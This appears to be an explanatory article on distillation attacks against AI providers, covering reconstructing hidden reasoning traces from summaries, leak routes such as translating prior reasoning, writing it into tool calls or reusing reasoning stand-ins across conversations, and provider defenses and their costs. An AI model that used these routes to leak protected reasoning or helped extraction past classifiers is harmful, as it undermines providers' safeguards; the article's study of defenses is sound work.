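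The researchers then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They expanded the summaries and answers from the ordinary APIs into reconstructed traces. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also obtained the full hidden traces through a flaw they had reported to the providers. More than 99% of these extracted traces closely matched the token counts the providers reported. Invented explanations would be unlikely to match so often, though matching lengths don't prove that the wording is the same. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructed traces performed about as well as those trained on the hidden ones.

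In one control experiment, training on traces that the small Llama model wrote without seeing any summaries gave no lasting gain, so the useful information came from the teacher. In another, training directly on the summaries gave no lasting gain either, so the expansion step was necessary.

Reinforcement learning can also cancel the effect of a defense that alters traces to make them less useful as training data. Before reinforcement learning, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 38.0% when trained on unaltered traces and 30.7% when trained on mildly altered ones. After reinforcement learning, the two students scored 40.6% and 41.3%, respectively. But reinforcement learning alone gave 40.3%, so the unaltered traces had added almost nothing on average. They had helped a little on Minerva Math, and the altered traces did too.

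Reinforcement learning did not undo the defense for the Llama student. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 27.9% with unaltered traces, 21.4% with mildly altered ones and 24.3% with none, so distilling from the altered traces was worse than not distilling at all. The same alteration had also reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 30%, a serious drawback for a defense. Together these results support the claim that reinforcement learning can undo a defense, and that testers should check for it, but they don't show that it always does.

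### Why the results may differ

OpenAI's finding that exact traces matter and Javaheri and colleagues' finding that attackers can do without them conflict less than they seem to. The studies differ in what the students learned from and in what came next:

| Study | Student | Tasks | Later reinforcement learning | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics, coding | None | Exact, prompted, reconstructed, summaries, answers |
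| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, 7 and 8 billion | Mathematics, science, coding | None | Exact (R1 only), reconstructed, summaries, answers |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Mainly Llama, 3 billion | Mathematics | A full stage | Exact, reconstructed, summaries |
| OpenAI | One starting model | Coding, cybersecurity | Light | Exact, summaries |

All four found unexpanded summaries worse than exact traces in at least some tests. Results differ on whether expanding the summaries makes up the difference, which OpenAI didn't test.

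Trace length probably matters here. Javaheri and colleagues limited their student models to 2,048 tokens of output, and Claude's hidden traces had a median length of just 175 tokens at the setting used for their main comparison. A summary can preserve most of a trace that short. The security tasks allowed hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a summary of that work is likely to leave out failed attempts, intermediate findings and reasons for changing course. A small model can fill in missing algebra far more easily than it can work out the result of a missing debugging step.

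Student size may also have hidden a difference. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini were slightly less useful on the harder tests than those from the open Qwen teacher. The student may have been too weak, or the questions too easy, for a stronger teacher's reasoning to help. Javaheri and colleagues checked whether the student could still improve and found that longer Claude traces helped marginally, at 2.6 times the API cost. But the main result did not replicate with other students. Qwen2.5 models scored the same whether they had trained on exact traces, reconstructed ones or none, and two other small models were too weak to use.

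OpenAI used a light round of reinforcement learning, and more might have closed the gap on SEC-bench Pro or widened the one on ExploitBench. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result with little computing, as in mathematics. A long security task takes more computing per attempt, so starting a student on better traces could save a great deal of it, even if a student trained on worse traces would eventually catch up. None of the four studies measured that saving. OpenAI is well placed to measure it, because it has the exact traces and could train a third group of students on reconstructions made from the same summaries.

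## Detection and countermeasures, and how well they tested

Providers try to stop extraction by checking each request and response, by restricting how their services reuse stored reasoning, and by looking for accounts that work together. Google says it can also make Gemini's outputs less useful for training, and academic researchers have tested several ways to do this.

### Checks on each request and response

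OpenAI trains the model itself to recognize and refuse attempts to extract its hidden reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, the training material includes attacks that once succeeded, and OpenAI also trains the model to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. For example, someone who asks why a proof works should still get an answer, which the model can write without copying from its hidden reasoning.

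The model will sometimes misjudge a request, so OpenAI adds an input classifier that flags likely extraction attempts and an output classifier that stops responses containing leaked reasoning. The output classifier can catch attacks that the input classifier misses, but it can't rely on matching words, because the leaked reasoning may be translated. Anthropic describes one company that had Claude translate its own earlier reasoning into various languages.

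Reasoning can also leak through tools. When an agent searches the web or edits a file, the model writes the text that goes to the tool, and the customer's software receives that text. A model could put its reasoning there instead of in the visible answer. O'Shei explains that OpenAI's output classifiers now scan this text before the customer's software receives it. The check is difficult because ordinary agents also use tools to save plans and notes, and a plan the customer asked for may look a lot like leaked reasoning.

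Anthropic introduced a two-stage classifier in October. Designs of this kind usually run a cheap check on everything and a more careful one on whatever the cheap check flags. Suppose the cheap check flags 2% of legitimate requests and the careful one wrongly confirms 4% of those. The system then blocks only 0.08% of legitimate requests. But if each stage catches 95% of the attacks it examines, the two together catch only about 90%. (These rates are invented.)

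### Tying stored reasoning to its conversation

An agent may need its earlier reasoning at every step of a long task. To keep that reasoning hidden from the customer, the service returns a stand-in that the customer's software sends back with the next request. Anthropic returns a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to look up the full trace, while OpenAI returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning.

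Several of the 2026 campaigns exploited a weakness that let a stand-in from one conversation work in another, where the model could turn it back into readable text. The people behind the July campaign therefore did not need to break OpenAI's encryption.

With GPT-6.2, OpenAI tied stored reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits the fourth message of a ten-message conversation, the API discards the reasoning that came after that message. OpenAI also stopped older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, since an attacker could otherwise use the least protected model available. These rules have an advantage over classifiers because they don't depend on guessing what a user intends, but they don't stop a model from revealing the trace it is writing for the current request.

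### Patterns across accounts

Anthropic used an example prompt, similar to ones it had seen, to show why a single request is hard to judge. The prompt casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". A company with a data-analysis product might write the same thing, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

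A single prompt asking for full reasoning is weak evidence of an extraction campaign. Suppose one request in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, every campaign request asks for full reasoning, and 1% of ordinary requests do too. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 from the campaign and 999 ordinary ones would ask for it. A provider that blocked them all would turn away about ten legitimate requests for every one from the campaign.

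Repeated prompts help identify extraction, but a company with a data-analysis product can also send the same instructions thousands of times a day. Several signals that unrelated customers rarely share are stronger evidence when they appear together. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload over many accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business.

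A limit on requests per account would have missed much of the July campaign against OpenAI, because most users sent only a few requests. Providers can catch that kind of activity only by linking the accounts. The agencies report that distillers' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so accounts also have to be linked across companies. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI shares them with other AI companies.

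When OpenAI links a group of accounts to a violation, it acts against the whole group. It now acts against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. Resellers replace banned accounts quickly, so the number reflects effort more than success. Anthropic has tried to make replacement accounts harder to open by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

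OpenAI's revised usage policy, which took effect on November 20, widened the rules it enforces. The policy explicitly prohibits attempts to extract protected reasoning. It also prohibits using OpenAI's models or their outputs to create training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data, if the purpose is to build a substitute for OpenAI's models. The prohibitions apply even to someone who works on another party's behalf and trains no model. Services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its approval in advance, but companies that build the models into their own apps do not.

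### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI tested its defenses with six attacker models. Each attacker saw only what an outside user would see and changed its approach in response to the target's replies. 日本時事新聞 gives the average attack success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, launch safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
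| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, weeks after the July campaign peaked, and the attackers still obtained earlier reasoning in more than half of their attempts. By November, the success rate had fallen by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning and 25 for current reasoning. This difference would be expected if tying reasoning to its conversation caused much of the decline for earlier reasoning, since the rule protects only that kind.

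The comparison can't confirm this, because both the model and its safeguards changed. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, so it could test the old model with them and separate the two effects.

The average success rate can also be much lower than the best attacker's. If the six attackers had equal weight and one of them achieved all the successes, its success rates against GPT-6.2 Astra would be 1.2% and 5.4%. An attacker with a 0.9% chance of success per attempt would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the provider might ban the account before the hundredth, but an attacker who finds a technique that works can use it again. OpenAI advises other developers to keep a record of successful attacks and retry them whenever the safeguards change.

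日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI didn't publish how often legitimate users were refused. Readers also need that figure to judge the results, because a model that refused every request for an explanation would have a very low attack success rate.

On October 12, Anthropic estimated from what it called early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Anthropic also said it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests.

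Unlike OpenAI's test, this estimate concerns real distillers. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If detected extraction fell from 1,000 units to 10 while another 50 units went undetected both before and after, Anthropic would measure a 99% reduction, but the true reduction would be 94%. The estimate also covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞. Resellers also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms, so some of the extraction may have moved there.

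Even a 99% reduction would leave a lot of data. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, 90% would leave about 300,000 a day and 99% would leave about 30,000, while the *s1* experiment used only 1,000 traces. The reduction would matter much more to a company that wanted millions of examples of long programming tasks.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures both concern exact traces. Neither would count a distiller who expands ordinary summaries into reconstructed traces.

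### Making outputs worse for training

A provider can answer a suspected distiller in a way that makes poor training data, instead of blocking it. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February that Google's real-time defenses "can degrade student model performance", but gave no method or measurement. The joint US advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, but warns that the companies it accuses run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

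The best-known academic method is antidistillation sampling. A language model normally picks each next token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes this step with the help of a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the distiller's unknown one. The proxy supplies a score $a(v)$ for each token $v$, which is higher if training on that token would do a student more harm. In outline, the teacher replaces its usual probability $p(v)$ with

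$$q(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda a(v)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the defense adds 1 to the exponent for the second token only. Its probability rises to 54%, and it becomes the most likely choice. The same boost would leave a token that started at 0.01% below 0.03%. A moderate defense therefore chooses mostly among tokens the teacher already considered plausible, while a strong one lets in stranger text.

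In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a setting at which the teacher still solved 80% of its problems, while the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the traces looked reasonable, but some included computer protocol codes in problems about schoolchildren's money. Kolter expected a distiller could write filters to get around the defense.

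*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports more of these artifacts. When given a question in English, the protected teacher sometimes switched languages partway through its reasoning or wrote meaningless fragments, but still reached the correct answer. A test that scores only final answers would miss this damage. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the proxy has to run while the teacher is writing.

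Dao and colleagues' alternative does this work in advance. They leave the teacher unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. To find the places where imitation is most fragile, they temporarily shift the proxy student's weights $\phi$ in the direction that makes the teacher's traces harder for it to predict:

$$\phi^+ = \phi + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\phi L(\phi)}{\lVert \nabla_\phi L(\phi)\rVert}$$

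Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\rho$ is the size of the step. The adapter then learns to move the teacher's predictions toward those of the shifted proxy, mainly where that proxy is uncertain and only among its most likely tokens. Other terms in the training objective keep the adapter close to the teacher's original predictions. When the two aims conflict, the procedure gives the defense more weight so that these terms don't cancel it.

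The provider can adjust the strength of the defense without retraining. The final logits are $z + \delta A(h)$, where $z$ is the teacher's original logits, $A(h)$ is the adapter's correction, and $\delta$ ranges from 0 (no defense) to 1 (full strength). Dao and colleagues report that the adapter substantially reduced successful imitation while the teacher's accuracy and fluency stayed close to normal.

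*The Distillation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a defense that combines the teacher's predictions with a proxy student's during generation. It takes less computation and needs no gradient calculations. More importantly, the paper contributes a harder test, using an adaptive student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples. Most evaluations assume a passive student that learns equally from everything it receives. The experiments found a large gap between the two, so a defense that looks strong against a passive student may do much less against a distiller who sorts the data first. Reinforcement learning after distillation can also undo some of these defenses. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defenses designed for whole batches of outputs could work better than ones that treat each output alone.

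Antidistillation sampling and Dao and colleagues' adapter were both designed for a teacher that shows its full traces. They might let a provider publish traces again at lower risk, but they add little for a provider that already hides them. To use the same idea, it would have to alter its summaries or answers, which customers rely on. A mistake there is worse than a mistaken block, because a customer whose request fails knows something went wrong and can complain, while one who receives a subtly altered answer may never find out.

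### What the defenses cost users

The rule that ties reasoning to its conversation affects many developers who have no interest in distillation. They routinely replace old messages with a summary or trim long tool results to save money or fit a model's length limit. Either edit now makes the service discard the reasoning that came after the edited text, and changing certain settings partway through a conversation can do the same. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which raises the bill, slows the response and can make the answer worse.

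OpenAI replies that developers should add to the end of a conversation and leave the earlier part unchanged. Those who need to shorten a conversation can use OpenAI's own compression feature, which keeps the later reasoning. This is workable for new software, but existing agents may need a redesign. Anthropic also asked some developers to change their software and acknowledged this as a drawback of its defenses.

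Another drawback Anthropic named is that it charges for requests it blocks. Its mistaken-block rate is under 0.1%, but an agent can make hundreds of requests in one job. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the blocks were spread evenly, a job of 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one mistaken block. In practice, the blocks probably fall most often on people who ask for detailed explanations, such as teachers and developers debugging code.

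O'Shei complains that customers who can't read the trace will be slower to notice an agent going wrong. This objection is harder to answer, although he accepts that traces are not always reliable. OpenAI justifies withholding them on safety grounds and still gives customers a summary. Its compression feature doesn't help customers spot problems, because it preserves the reasoning only for the model. Customers can still log every tool call and see what an agent did, but they will miss a warning sign that appears only in the trace unless the summary includes it.
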